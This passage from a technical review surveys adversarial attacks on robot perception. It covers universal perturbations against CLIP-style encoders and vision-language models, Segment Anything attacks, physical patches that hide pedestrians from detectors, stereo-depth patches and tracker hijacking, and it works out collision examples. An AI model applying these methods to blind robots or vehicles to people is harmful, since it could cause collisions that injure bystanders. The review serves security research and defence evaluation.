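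The photographs used to compute the pattern also matter little. When Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with the captioned photographs of MSCOCO, the drop with 16 surrogates changed from 69.2% to 65.4%. Zhang and colleagues had already found that an attacker can compute targeted patterns from unrelated images, and this result extends that finding to untargeted patterns on CLIP-style encoders. The surrogates' training data has more influence on the pattern's appearance. Most patterns resembled buildings, but surrogates fine-tuned on satellite and aerial photographs produced patterns that looked like aerial photographs.

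The patterns looked like buildings, but one of OpenAI's encoders labelled 76.0% of the altered traffic signs as the triangle that warns of ice, and 30.7% of the altered scenes as a cheese factory. On ImageNet, its most frequent label covered only 18.0% of the images. An untargeted pattern can therefore make an encoder give very different pictures the same wrong label, but which label it gives, and how often, depends on the list of labels available.

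Huang and colleagues also computed targeted patterns for ten sentences. They added the target sentence to each dataset's labels and counted how often the victim picked it. With 64 surrogates, the victim picked it for 80.4% of images on average, and for 57.2% on ImageNet. Park and colleagues had found that universal patterns transferred poorly when only the intended label counted as a success, but they used a single convolutional surrogate. With many related surrogates, an attacker can evidently choose the wrong answer and still have the pattern transfer.

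### From the encoder to captions and answers

Classification uses one vector that summarises the whole image, whereas a VLA model's language model receives the separate image tokens. Models that caption images and answer questions about them are closer to a VLA model, because they too feed an encoder's output to a language model. Huang and colleagues applied their patterns to four of these, and measured the drop in the standard captioning score on MSCOCO and in accuracy on two sets of questions. One of these, VizWiz, consists of photographs and questions from blind people. The results with 64 surrogates were:

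| Model | Encoder | Drop in captioning | Drop on OK-VQA questions | Drop on VizWiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA contain the same encoder, yet the same pattern damaged OpenFlamingo's captions nearly twice as much as LLaVA's. The damage differed even more between BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, which also share an encoder. Image size may explain part of the difference between BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, since Huang and colleagues had to stretch the pattern by different amounts for the two models. They list OpenFlamingo and LLaVA at the same image size, so the difference between those two more likely arises in the modules after the encoder.

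*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) offers a possible reason. It compared which parts of an image matter most to several encoders and to a language model that uses such an encoder. These regions differed between encoders, and the regions an encoder was most sensitive to were not always the ones the language model relied on for its answer. A perturbation could therefore change many features that the language model hardly uses. If the same is true of robots, one perturbation could harm two policies with identical encoders to very different degrees.

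A larger pool of surrogates helped less reliably here than in classification. For all four models, moving from 32 to 64 encoders raised the captioning drop but lowered the drop on VizWiz. For MiniGPT-4 on VizWiz, an older attack designed for image classifiers did better than X-Transfer, at 8.7%.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes noise that draws an encoder's attention to irrelevant parts of an image. It reports that the noise lowered performance on several tasks, even though the attacker did not know which task the encoder would be used for. This makes it more plausible that damage at the encoder affects many kinds of output, but the noise was made separately for each image, so it was not a universal perturbation.

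### The patch and L2 versions

The bound of 12 limits the change to each colour value separately. In a second version of X-Transfer, Huang and colleagues instead penalised the pattern's L2 norm, a measure of its overall size, which allows large changes in some places if others change little. In a third version, they optimised a patch together with its shape and position, using a penalty on its area to keep it small without fixing its size.

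With pools of 16, 32 and 64 surrogates, the L2 version reduced classification accuracy by 74.0%, 82.9% and 89.7%. The patch reduced it by 49.9%, 55.9% and 96.0%. Huang and colleagues also loosened the penalties as the pools grew, so the improvement may not be due to the extra surrogates alone. The weight on the patch's area fell from 0.00003 to 0.00002 to 0.00001, which allowed the patch from the largest pool to cover more of the picture. That may explain much of the jump from 55.9% to 96.0%. The main version avoids this problem because its bound is fixed at 12, and its gain from 16 to 64 surrogates was a modest 6.4 points.

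*Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) also computed universal patches, each from 1,000 captioned photographs, and reported that they worked on a second dataset and on other models. The patches in both studies are digital.

### Which surrogates help

The architecture of the surrogates can matter as much as their number. Huang and colleagues found that patterns computed on convolutional CLIP encoders did poorly against vision transformers, while patterns computed on transformers carried over to convolutional networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of attacks tailored to single images, found a similar gap: a basic attack computed on four convolutional networks together succeeded on 99 to 100% of images against those networks, but on only 32.2% against a standard vision transformer. Convolutional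 surrogates are therefore a poor choice for attacking robot encoders, which are mostly transformers.

Training method matters too. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on software agents that work under a price limit, includes a rough test on other encoders. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on an OpenAI CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on a SigLIP encoder and 39% on InternViT. The paper rounds these figures and calls them indicative, so they support only the order of magnitude. They suggest that an attack relying on features specific to CLIP can lose almost half its success rate even on SigLIP, a near relative of CLIP.

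In the same study, the second surrogate brought most of the benefit. Success against GPT-4o rose from 13 or 16% with one surrogate to 41% with two, and only to 45% with four. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), which attacked leading commercial models, reached 81.4% with three surrogates and as little as 60.0% with fewer. Success with few surrogates has clearly improved since X-Transfer, at least for attacks that compute a new perturbation for every image. But the attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* needs about 245 seconds per image, and a robot's camera takes several images each second. A fixed pattern, even a weaker one, is therefore more useful to an attacker targeting a moving robot.

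### Encoders trained in other ways

Most of the evidence on DINOv2, which was trained without captions, comes from perturbations computed separately for each image. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that DINOv2 was robust to blur, JPEG compression and loss of colour, but that its performance collapsed under PGD, a standard gradient attack. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), an attack with full access to DINOv2 rotated its features almost 90 degrees, and both classification and segmentation failed completely. These results show that DINOv2 is easy to mislead one image at a time, but not whether many images share the same weak directions, as a universal perturbation requires.

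Older evidence indicates that training on images alone does not make an encoder immune to universal perturbations. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) trained a generator to produce universal noise or patches against pre-trained encoders, including Barlow Twins, which learns without captions. The attacker had access to the encoder itself, so the result is not evidence about whether patterns computed on CLIP-style surrogates would work against such encoders.

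The most thorough tests of universal perturbations outside the CLIP family are on Segment Anything (SAM), Meta's series of models for outlining objects. In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed a single perturbation that made the first SAM produce invalid outlines for most images. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) needed only 100 images to compute such a perturbation. In most cases it made SAM outline almost nothing, and it did only slightly less damage than perturbations tailored to each image.

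SAM2, which follows an object through a video, was harder to attack. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the universal attack from *DarkSAM* (2024) cut SAM's segmentation score by 98.25% but SAM2's by only 22.26%. The paper attributes the difference partly to memory. SAM2 stores features from earlier frames, so altering a single frame does little harm while the stored features are clean. A universal perturbation is present in every frame and corrupts the memory as well. To exploit this, Zhou and colleagues designed a pattern, with a bound of 10, that was optimized in part to make each altered frame's features differ from the previous frame's. On three sets of videos, the overlap between SAM2's outlines and the correct ones fell to between 34% and 42%, compared with an average above 76% on clean images and video.

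SAM3 finds every object that matches a short phrase, which is close to what a robot needs when someone asks it for "the red cup". *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) attacked it with a perturbation computed on 1,500 video frames, again with a bound of 10. The perturbation lowers SAM3's confidence that the requested object is present. On other videos from the same dataset, the overlap for written requests fell from 68.5% to zero. On three new datasets, where the user pointed at the object, it fell from 69–85% to 6–8%. Drawing a box around the object gave some protection, keeping the overlap at 25–41%.

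These attacks on SAM2 and SAM3 required the parameters of the target model or a close variant. Zhou and colleagues found some transfer between SAM3, its update SAM3.1 and a smaller version, but warn that the pattern may not work on SAM or SAM2. A pattern that works well on new videos may therefore still fail on the previous generation of the same model.

For depth estimation, the evidence is indirect. According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), recent models build on DINOv2, DINOv3 or the image generator Stable Diffusion and are trained further on images with measured distances. A pattern that distorted DINOv2's features might therefore also distort a depth model's distance estimates, unless the further training changed the encoder enough to prevent it. There seems to be no published test of a single universal perturbation on such a depth model, on DINOv3 or on SigLIP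 2. The lack of a SigLIP 2 test matters for GR00T N1.7, which uses that encoder.

### How well the evidence supports each kind of transfer

| Transfer to | Support | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images | Strong | Huang and colleagues on ImageNet; Zhou and colleagues on SAM3 | Few images from robot cameras |
| New datasets | Strong | Drops of 57 to 98% on seven datasets with one pattern | Mostly web photographs and public video |
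| New encoders | Good within the CLIP family, weak outside it | Nine victims outside the surrogate pool | DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 as victims of CLIP-based patterns |
| New tasks | Moderate and uneven | Drops of 4 to 67% in captioning and question answering | Depth, and any task that ends in a movement |

Nearly all of these tests assume that the attacker can alter every pixel after the camera takes the image, and that the pattern lines up with it. Huang and colleagues resized the pattern to fit each model's input, but a robot's software may crop or rescale the camera image in ways the attacker does not know. None of these experiments printed a pattern and photographed it, so they give no estimate of how much of its effect would remain after printing and under changes in lighting and viewpoint.

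The scores also count mistakes that may not matter to a robot. A classifier that confuses two models of car loses accuracy on one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, but a delivery robot would avoid either car. A small error in an object's position could make a gripper miss, even though it leaves a caption unchanged.

The SAM2 and SAM3 tests include motion, but only in recorded video, where the next frame doesn't depend on the model's output. A robot that overlooks a box keeps driving, and its next image shows the box larger and from a different angle. The robot may then detect the box in time to stop, or the perturbation may hide the box until the robot hits it.

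## Image and camera tests on detectors: missed people and misread obstacles

A modular robot plans its path around the boxes that its detector draws, so a person without a box can be missing from the plan. Most patch attacks on detectors aim to cause this. Researchers usually test them on YOLO, a family of fast, mostly convolutional detectors, and check only the boxes, with no robot acting on them.

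### How a patch changes a detector's output

For each image, a typical YOLO detector proposes thousands of candidate boxes. Every candidate has coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object at all) and a score for each class, such as person or car. As Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, the detector multiplies two of these numbers to get a box's final confidence:

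confidence = objectness × class score

It then discards all boxes below a confidence threshold. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, put this threshold at around 0.5 for most systems. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same person, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It keeps the most confident box and deletes any others that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

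Suppose a detector multiplies each box's objectness by its person score to get a confidence, discards boxes below 0.5, and deletes the weaker of two boxes whose IoU is above 0.45. One box surrounds a person's whole body, with an objectness and a person score of 0.95 each, so its confidence is 0.90. Another box surrounds only the top 48% of the body and has a confidence of 0.70. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.48, so the detector outputs only the larger one. Now the person puts on a patch that lowers both scores of the larger box to 0.70. Its confidence drops to 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and the detector discards it. But if the smaller box still has a confidence of 0.55, the detector outputs that box, because there is no longer a stronger one overlapping it. To hide the person, the patch has to lower the confidence of every box on them below 0.5.

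Lowering the threshold would restore the larger box but also produce more false boxes elsewhere. It may not help much against a strong attack. *AdvReal* (2025), which optimised a pattern for a whole outfit, still reported attack success rates above 60% on YOLOv5 with a threshold of 0.1.

A patch can also leave the box in place and change its class. If the person score falls to 0.2 and the score for "potted plant" rises to 0.9, the robot still has an obstacle to avoid, but it might pass closer or faster than it would pass a person. If the patch shrinks or shifts the box, the robot may misjudge where the person is standing. A patch can also make the detector report objects that are not there, and the robot may stop unnecessarily. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between patterns that weaken a person's features across the whole body and patterns that draw the detector's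 attention to themselves. The second kind tends to produce spurious boxes instead of hiding the person completely.

TriPatch, a method by Yan and colleagues, attacks several stages of detection at once. It lowers the confidence of boxes labelled as people, reduces their IoU with the correct boxes, and penalises overlap between confident boxes to disrupt the removal of duplicates. Dropping any one of these objectives weakened the attack on YOLOv5. The overlap penalty probably helps because it also penalises high confidence, since reducing overlap alone would make boxes more likely to survive duplicate removal. Lowering confidence seems to be essential. When Cao and colleagues optimised a patch only to reduce IoU, the IoU fell to about 0.6, but the patch did not hide a person in any image.

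Not every detector has all of these stages. YOLOv8 and later versions have no separate objectness score, and DETR-type detectors learn to output one box per object without a step that removes duplicates. A patch optimised against a stage the attacked detector lacks can therefore work only through its other effects.

### How many people actually vanish

Most studies measure the damage by average precision, which can make patches look more dangerous than they are. This metric usually counts a detection as correct only if its box has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the labeled box. A box around someone's head and shoulders may fail this test, and a person covered by three fragments can count as one miss and three false detections. As Cao and colleagues point out, a vehicle would probably still brake in both cases.

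They therefore count an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box. On INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, their patch for YOLOv2 cut average precision on seven other detectors to 21, yet in 72% of the images every person still had a box that covered at least part of them.

*AdvReal* counts an attack as successful if either the confidence or the IoU falls below 0.5, so a badly placed box is enough. Its outfit pattern had a 99.6% success rate when tuned to and tested on Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional detector. The rate fell to 6.7% with the IoU limit at 0.1, where only a box almost entirely off the person counts as a miss. Nearly everyone in the test still had a box, and the pattern had mostly moved or resized it. On YOLOv2, the same change lowered the success rate from 86.8% to 45.0%, so the pattern for that detector did hide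 many people.

Attacks succeed more easily on crowded images under the stricter measure of Cao and colleagues, because everyone in the image has a patch and one missed person counts as success. Even random patches succeeded on 16 to 23% of images when tested against eight older detectors. The success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the random-patch control, and they do not give the probability that a detector will miss a particular person.

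### Recent patches that hide people

Many earlier attacks pasted a flat square onto photographs of people, which ignores how clothes fold and people turn. *AdvReal* optimises its pattern jointly on photographs and on 3D models of people with wrinkled clothes and lighting that matches a street scene. Optimised against YOLOv2, the pattern succeeded in an average of 66.8% of digital tests across seven other detectors, compared with 24.7% for AdvPatch, a much-copied patch from 2019, and 4.3% for random noise. On YOLOv12, the newest detector tested, the pattern reached 70.1%. The paper's abstract presents this figure as a physical result, but it comes from the digital experiments.

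Attackers usually optimise patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide, in which people look large. Driving images are at least 1,200 pixels wide, and the people and patches in them take up much less of the picture. To account for this, Cao and colleagues padded about half of their training images to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, which makes each person smaller relative to the whole image. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, their patch hid at least one person in 31 to 56% of images on seven other detectors, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 17 to 23% for random patches and 19 to 32% for AdvPatch. On YOLOv4, AdvPatch's 19.5% was barely above the 18.2% for a random patch. A well-known patch may therefore work little better than a random one when the detector and the dataset change.

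Distance causes a similar problem, because fine detail blurs as the patch gets smaller in the image. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) built patches from single-colour clusters of pixels and let the optimiser adjust the clusters' colours and boundaries. With full access to YOLOv2, the better of their patches lowered its average precision from 100 to 16.3, compared with 25.0 for AdvPatch and 92.2 for a random patch. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were ineffective, but using more than that brought no further gain.

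TriPatch, from April 2026, produced some of the lowest scores. When the patch was trained on the same detector it attacked, average precision on INRIA fell to 0.9 for YOLOv2, 7.0 for YOLOv9 and 28.4 for Faster R-CNN. It stayed below 45 for every pairing of training and target detectors among the eight tested. Yan and colleagues report no random-patch control, but the random patch of Bagley and colleagues barely affected YOLOv2 on INRIA, so visual clutter probably explains little of the drop. These scores do not measure how many people the detectors missed completely.

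An attacker can make a detector miss people by changing only the background. In *Adversarial Background*, a conference poster, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues covered the scene behind the person with an optimised texture. In simulation, YOLOv5s's recall for people (the share it detected) fell by 43 percentage points. The attack needs a large surface in the right place, but it would work on unwitting passers-by.

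### From YOLO to transformer detectors

*AdvReal*, Bagley and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all report results for patches made with YOLOv2 as the surrogate, so we can compare how well these patches transfer to different victim models. Higher figures in the table mean more harm.

| Study | Victim | Harm measured | Random patch | Patch for YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvReal* | YOLOv12 | People missed or badly boxed | 5.0% | 70.1% |
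| *AdvReal* | Faster R-CNN | People missed or badly boxed | 0.4% | 51.1% |
| *AdvReal* | Deformable DETR | People missed or badly boxed | 3.7% | 59.1% |
| Bagley and colleagues | YOLOv5x | Loss of average precision | 11.6 points | 21.7 points |
| Bagley and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Loss of average precision | 5.5 points | 31.1 points |
| Bagley and colleagues | DETR | Loss of average precision | 22.3 points | 51.1 points |
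| Cao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Images with a person left unboxed | 23.1% | 47.5% |
| Cao and colleagues | YOLO11 | Images with a person left unboxed | Not reported | 45.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | RT-DETRv2 | Images with a person left unboxed | Not reported | 42.2% |

None of the detectors that contain transformers (DETR, Deformable DETR and RT-DETRv2) was clearly safer than the convolutional detectors. In Bagley and colleagues' tests, adversarial patches reduced DETR's score much more than Faster R-CNN's, seemingly because DETR is more sensitive to having part of the person covered. A random patch alone lowered DETR's score by 22 points. The optimised pattern lowered it by a further 29, against 26 for Faster R-CNN, so the two detectors seem about equally sensitive to the pattern itself.

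The choice of surrogate made only a moderate difference. Cao and colleagues computed patches on each of eight older detectors. Depending on the surrogate, RT-DETRv2 failed to box a person in 34 to 46% of images, YOLOv8 in 35 to 43% and YOLO11 in 39 to 52%. An attacker may also use more than one surrogate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimised patches on two detectors together and reports that they substantially degraded other detectors.

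A detector's size can matter more than its architecture. One of Bagley and colleagues' patches reduced average precision to 27.5 for YOLOv5n, the smallest model in its series, but only to 78.3 for YOLOv5x, the largest. Small detectors suit robots with limited onboard computing power, so these robots may also be easier to attack.

All three transformer detectors normally pass features from a convolutional network to a transformer, so they are poor stand-ins for detectors built on large pretrained encoders such as DINOv2. *Vision Transformers* (2025) comes closer. It tested patches designed for convolutional detectors on vision transformers that classify images. The attack succeeded 40.0% of the time on a standard Google model, 65.2% on Meta's DINOv3 and 99.97% on the original DINO. The patches can affect these encoders, but the success rates vary so widely that the effect on any one encoder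 is hard to predict. The paper has no random-patch control, so some of the errors may come from covering part of the picture. It also leaves tests on detectors to future work, including tests on RF-DETR, which uses a DINOv2 encoder.

Patches seem to mislead ordinary transformer detectors about as often as they mislead newer versions of YOLO, so results on YOLO are reasonable evidence for those detectors. For detectors with large pretrained encoders, YOLO results are weak evidence either way. An attacker may not need to transfer a patch from another model to these detectors, because the encoder's parameters are often public.

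### Distance, angle, light and printing

For its camera tests, *AdvReal* printed patterns on long-sleeved tops and trousers, with 14 patches on each outfit. The victim was YOLOv5, with about 37 images at each distance. The table gives the success rates for AdvPatch and for two of the new patterns, which differ in their surrogate:

| Pattern | Light | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Good | 81% | 35% | 27% |
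| AdvPatch | Poor | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| AdvReal, from YOLOv2 | Good | 81% | 93% | 97% |
| AdvReal, from YOLOv2 | Poor | 94% | 94% | 34% |
| AdvReal, from Deformable DETR | Good | 86% | 92% | 86% |
| AdvReal, from Deformable DETR | Poor | 53% | 87% | 93% |

In good light, AdvPatch lost most of its effect between 2 and 4 metres, while the new patterns did not. In poor light, the new patterns became erratic. As distance increased, the success rate of one fell from 94% to 34%, while the other's rose from 53% to 93%. With 37 images, chance can explain differences of about 15 points, but not swings this large. The test also had no control with ordinary clothes, which matters most in poor light, when a detector may miss people who wear no patch.

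Bagley and colleagues ran a more controlled test by mounting a screen on life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and showing each pattern in exactly the same position, with a black screen and random noise for comparison. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres, the horizontal angle up to 45 degrees to either side and the vertical angle up to 20 degrees. Their patches generally weakened with distance, but the detector also became less confident about cut-outs with a black screen or noise. Without these controls, the patches would have seemed more effective than they were. The results also contained large, unexplained jumps, and although patches usually worked best when viewed head-on, some kept working at extreme angles.

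Bagley and colleagues' patches were less reliable on real people, and failed in most poses where the person turned or moved sideways. They also tested the patches physically on detectors other than the surrogate, but called the results "not good enough to be reported". The same patches had transferred fairly well in digital tests, so digital transfer rates are a poor guide to physical ones. *AdvReal* did report high physical success on YOLOv5 using other models as surrogates, but its patterns covered a whole outfit and were tested at no more than 4 metres.

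Yan and colleagues tested TriPatch at shorter range. A volunteer wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side. The attack was stronger at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and more consistent from the front than from the side. Each combination of distance and angle had only 20 trials, so even 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The distances tested are more relevant to a robot that works next to people than to one that must detect them from across a warehouse.

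*AdvReal* filmed people in its patterned outfits as they turned in a full circle, ten times for each pattern and against different backgrounds. The attack worked best from the front and back and less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern and relatively more of the face, hands and feet. Cameras mounted high up also make the attack harder, because they see the clothes at a steep angle. *AdvSerial* therefore optimises its pattern over rendered sequences of a moving person seen from above. The optimisation rewards long unbroken runs of missed frames, since a tracker can bridge a gap of one or two.

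Of these studies, the road test by Cao and colleagues comes closest to a robot's own view. They drove a car carrying an iPhone at about 7 km/h towards a person who stood still facing the camera with an A4 patch on their chest. YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector from 2020, missed the person for 2.30 seconds without interruption, from just under 4 metres away until contact. With three earlier patches, the longest gaps in detection lasted between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds. When the person held a blank sheet of paper instead, the detector's confidence stayed above 0.9.

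At that speed, the approach from 20 metres takes about 10 seconds. The longest gap in detection lasted 2.30 seconds, so the detector must have registered the person at least occasionally during the approach. Whether this is enough to stop a vehicle depends on its tracking and planning software. Cao and colleagues do not specify which surrogate they used for the printed patch, so the test does not establish that the attack works on an unfamiliar detector.

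Printing adds errors because printers cannot reproduce every colour and lose fine detail. Tests on a screen avoid these errors. Onoda and colleagues displayed their background texture on a 70-inch monitor and prevented detection in 70% of video frames, but a monitor emits its own light, whereas a printed poster would depend on the light in the room. Most attackers try to limit printing errors by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and some also favour printable colours.

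### Depth and free space

A detector draws boxes only for the classes it was trained on, which may not include pallets or fallen branches, so a robot also needs some measure of distance to avoid them. Monocular depth estimation infers distances from a single image, using cues such as an object's apparent size and where it meets the ground. A patch can falsify these cues. Researchers have attacked depth estimation models with printed patches since at least 2022, and *SwitchPatch* (2025) also lists a 2024 attack that involves road markings.

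Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected light patterns onto an object instead of using printed ones. They measured each pattern's effect on the depth model and used an evolutionary algorithm to improve the patterns. Because they took these measurements in the real setting, the method automatically accounted for the properties of the projector and camera. The attack made parts of the object disappear from the estimated scene. It requires a projector aimed at the object, and strong daylight would probably wash out the pattern.

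Many robots measure depth with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift gives its distance:

distance = f × B / d

f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 600 and B = 5 cm, an object 1 metre away shifts by 30 pixels. The calculation is correct only if the program matches the right points in the two images. If a surface has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the program may match a stripe with its neighbour. A shift of 20 pixels instead of 30 would place the object at 1.5 metres, half a metre behind its true position.

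*DepthVanish* (2025) found that the spacing and repetition of a patch's texture influence how well it misleads stereo systems, which fits this explanation. An earlier stereo patch had failed in physical tests against RAFT-Stereo, a neural network for stereo matching, and Intel's RealSense depth camera. *DepthVanish* optimises texture and spacing together and claims its patch is the first to work both digitally and physically on modern stereo networks.

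The size of the false region matters as much as the size of the error. The attack in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) is designed to falsify distances only within the patch's own area. A small patch of this kind could not hide a whole pallet, because the robot would still measure the rest of the pallet correctly. The attack assumes no access to the victim's parameters, so the attacker either queries an identical vehicle or relies on a surrogate.

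A depth map can reveal a person the detector missed, as long as the same patch does not mislead both programs. The patch may be more likely to mislead both if they share a pretrained encoder, as a detector and a recent depth model would if both used DINOv2.

Some robots use free-space segmentation, which labels each pixel as drivable floor or obstacle. The detector and depth studies above did not test attacks on this labelling. The nearest evidence comes from the digital attacks on segmentation with DINOv2 and Segment Anything, which alter the whole image and do not aim to turn an obstacle into floor. An attacker would need a connected strip of false floor at least 50 centimetres wide to open a false path for a robot of that width. A fall in overall segmentation accuracy does not show that an attack has produced such a strip, because the errors may be scattered or may turn floor into obstacles,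 which would block the robot.

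## System studies: from a missed detection to a collision or a stop

A modular robot can miss a person in one camera image and still stop in time, because the programs that process the detector's output combine detections from many images, often with data from other sensors. These programs can also prolong a brief error. To measure the effect on movement, researchers run the whole system, usually in a simulator. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, describes recorded drives as insufficient for this purpose and uses closed-loop tests.

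### From the detector to the brakes

The detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive images into a track, an estimate of one object's position and velocity. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design, in which a Kalman filter predicts where each tracked object will be in the next image. The tracker matches each new box to the prediction it overlaps best and uses the box to correct the track. It starts a track only after the detector has found the object in H images in a row, and deletes one only after R images without a match. For a camera taking 30 images a second, the paper cites recommended values of 6 for H and 60 for R.

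With these values, the tracker filters out only false boxes that last less than 0.2 seconds and bridges only gaps of less than 2 seconds in an existing track. It also recognises every new object 0.2 seconds late, and during a gap it uses the object's last known velocity, which is wrong if the object turns.

The robot then enters the tracks in a cost grid, a map of the floor that assigns each cell a penalty for driving through it. Many robots enter laser or depth readings in the same grid. If the detector misses a person but a laser scanner picks up their legs, the robot marks those cells as occupied and avoids the person as it would a box or a chair. A robot that relies on one camera has no such backup. False obstacles can also remain in the grid after the error that caused them has ended, until later readings clear the cells.

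The planner searches the grid for the path with the lowest total penalty and searches again when the grid changes. It can usually route the robot around a false obstacle, but if a person is missing from the grid, it may plan a path straight through them. Emergency braking can still prevent a collision if it uses a sensor the patch does not affect. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated such safeguards for OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. Emergency braking took priority over all other interventions, and the simulated driver needed 2.5 seconds to react to a warning. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 metres in that time, so a human supervisor with the same reaction time would be little help.

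### Worked example: stopping distance

Suppose a robot moves at v = 1.5 m/s, takes t = 0.3 s to react and brakes at a = 1.5 m/s². It needs

stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres

The robot loses a person from its grid at 4 metres. If the person reappears after 2 seconds, the robot has moved 3 metres and has 1 metre left, so it hits the person at about 0.8 m/s. If they reappear after 1.5 seconds, 1.75 metres remain and the robot stops about half a metre short. The longest gap it can tolerate is (4 − 1.2) / 1.5, or just under 1.9 seconds. If the same 2-second gap began at 6 metres, the robot would still have 3 metres to stop.

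The example assumes that no track covers the gap in detections. A tracker that kept a person's track for 2 seconds after the last detection would prevent the collision, but only if it had started the track before the gap.

### Worked example: a track that never forms

Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row to start tracking a person, and a patch cuts the detection rate from 100% to 50% per image. If detections are independent across images, ten images can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of hits and misses. Of these, 504 contain no run of three hits, so there is a 49% chance that the robot has not started a track after ten images. The chance falls to 21% after 20 images and 9% after 30.

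In practice, misses are not independent from one image to the next. At ten images a second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s advances only 15 centimetres between images, so the patch has nearly the same size, angle and lighting in consecutive images. A detector usually gives similar outputs for similar images, so hits and misses come in runs.

Such runs can help or harm the robot. If the outcome changes only every five images, ten images contain two blocks, and the tracker fails to start a track only when both are misses, which happens 25% of the time. But if one outcome lasts for all 30 images, the chance of having no track stays at 50% instead of falling to 9%. Runs also make it easier for a patch to delete an existing track. Suppose the tracker deletes a track after six missed images in a row. If each image has an independent 50% chance of being missed, any given six images are all missed only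 1.6% of the time, but a single bad viewing angle that lasts for six images deletes the track.

### Attacks designed for the tracker

Jia and colleagues were the first to attack detection and tracking together. They calculated that a patch that only erases boxes would have to succeed in more than 98% of images to delete a track with R set to 60, a rate no attack had reached. This calculation assumes that failures are evenly spread. A patch with a much lower average success rate could also delete the track if it succeeded in 60 consecutive images.

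Jia and colleagues found a quicker method, which they call tracker hijacking. Their patch erases the correct box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the existing track and estimates a sideways velocity for the object. By the time the patch stops working, the predicted position has drifted too far to match the correct box. The tracker keeps the false track for up to R images, while the real object has to be detected H times before it gets a new one.

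Jia and colleagues tested hijacking on 20 clips of recorded driving, with YOLOv3 as the detector. It succeeded nearly every time when it misled the detector in three consecutive images, while an attack that only erased boxes succeeded at most 25% of the time. With the recommended settings, a real car would then be missing for 0.2 seconds and a phantom car would remain for 2 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers only 30 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so the phantom is probably the bigger problem for a slow robot. Jia and colleagues computed the attack pattern for particular images and left physical patches to future work. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) extended this work to trackers that follow pedestrians.

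### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether earlier stop-sign patches would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size patched signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. A tracker, the lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot handled the rest of the driving pipeline.

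None of the five combinations of patch and detector caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most effective hid the sign in 71% of images. The patches worked mainly at long range, and the tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. One patch for YOLOv3 still allowed detection in 90.4% of images between 15 and 20 metres. At that rate, the chance of six misses in a row is less than one in a million if misses are independent.

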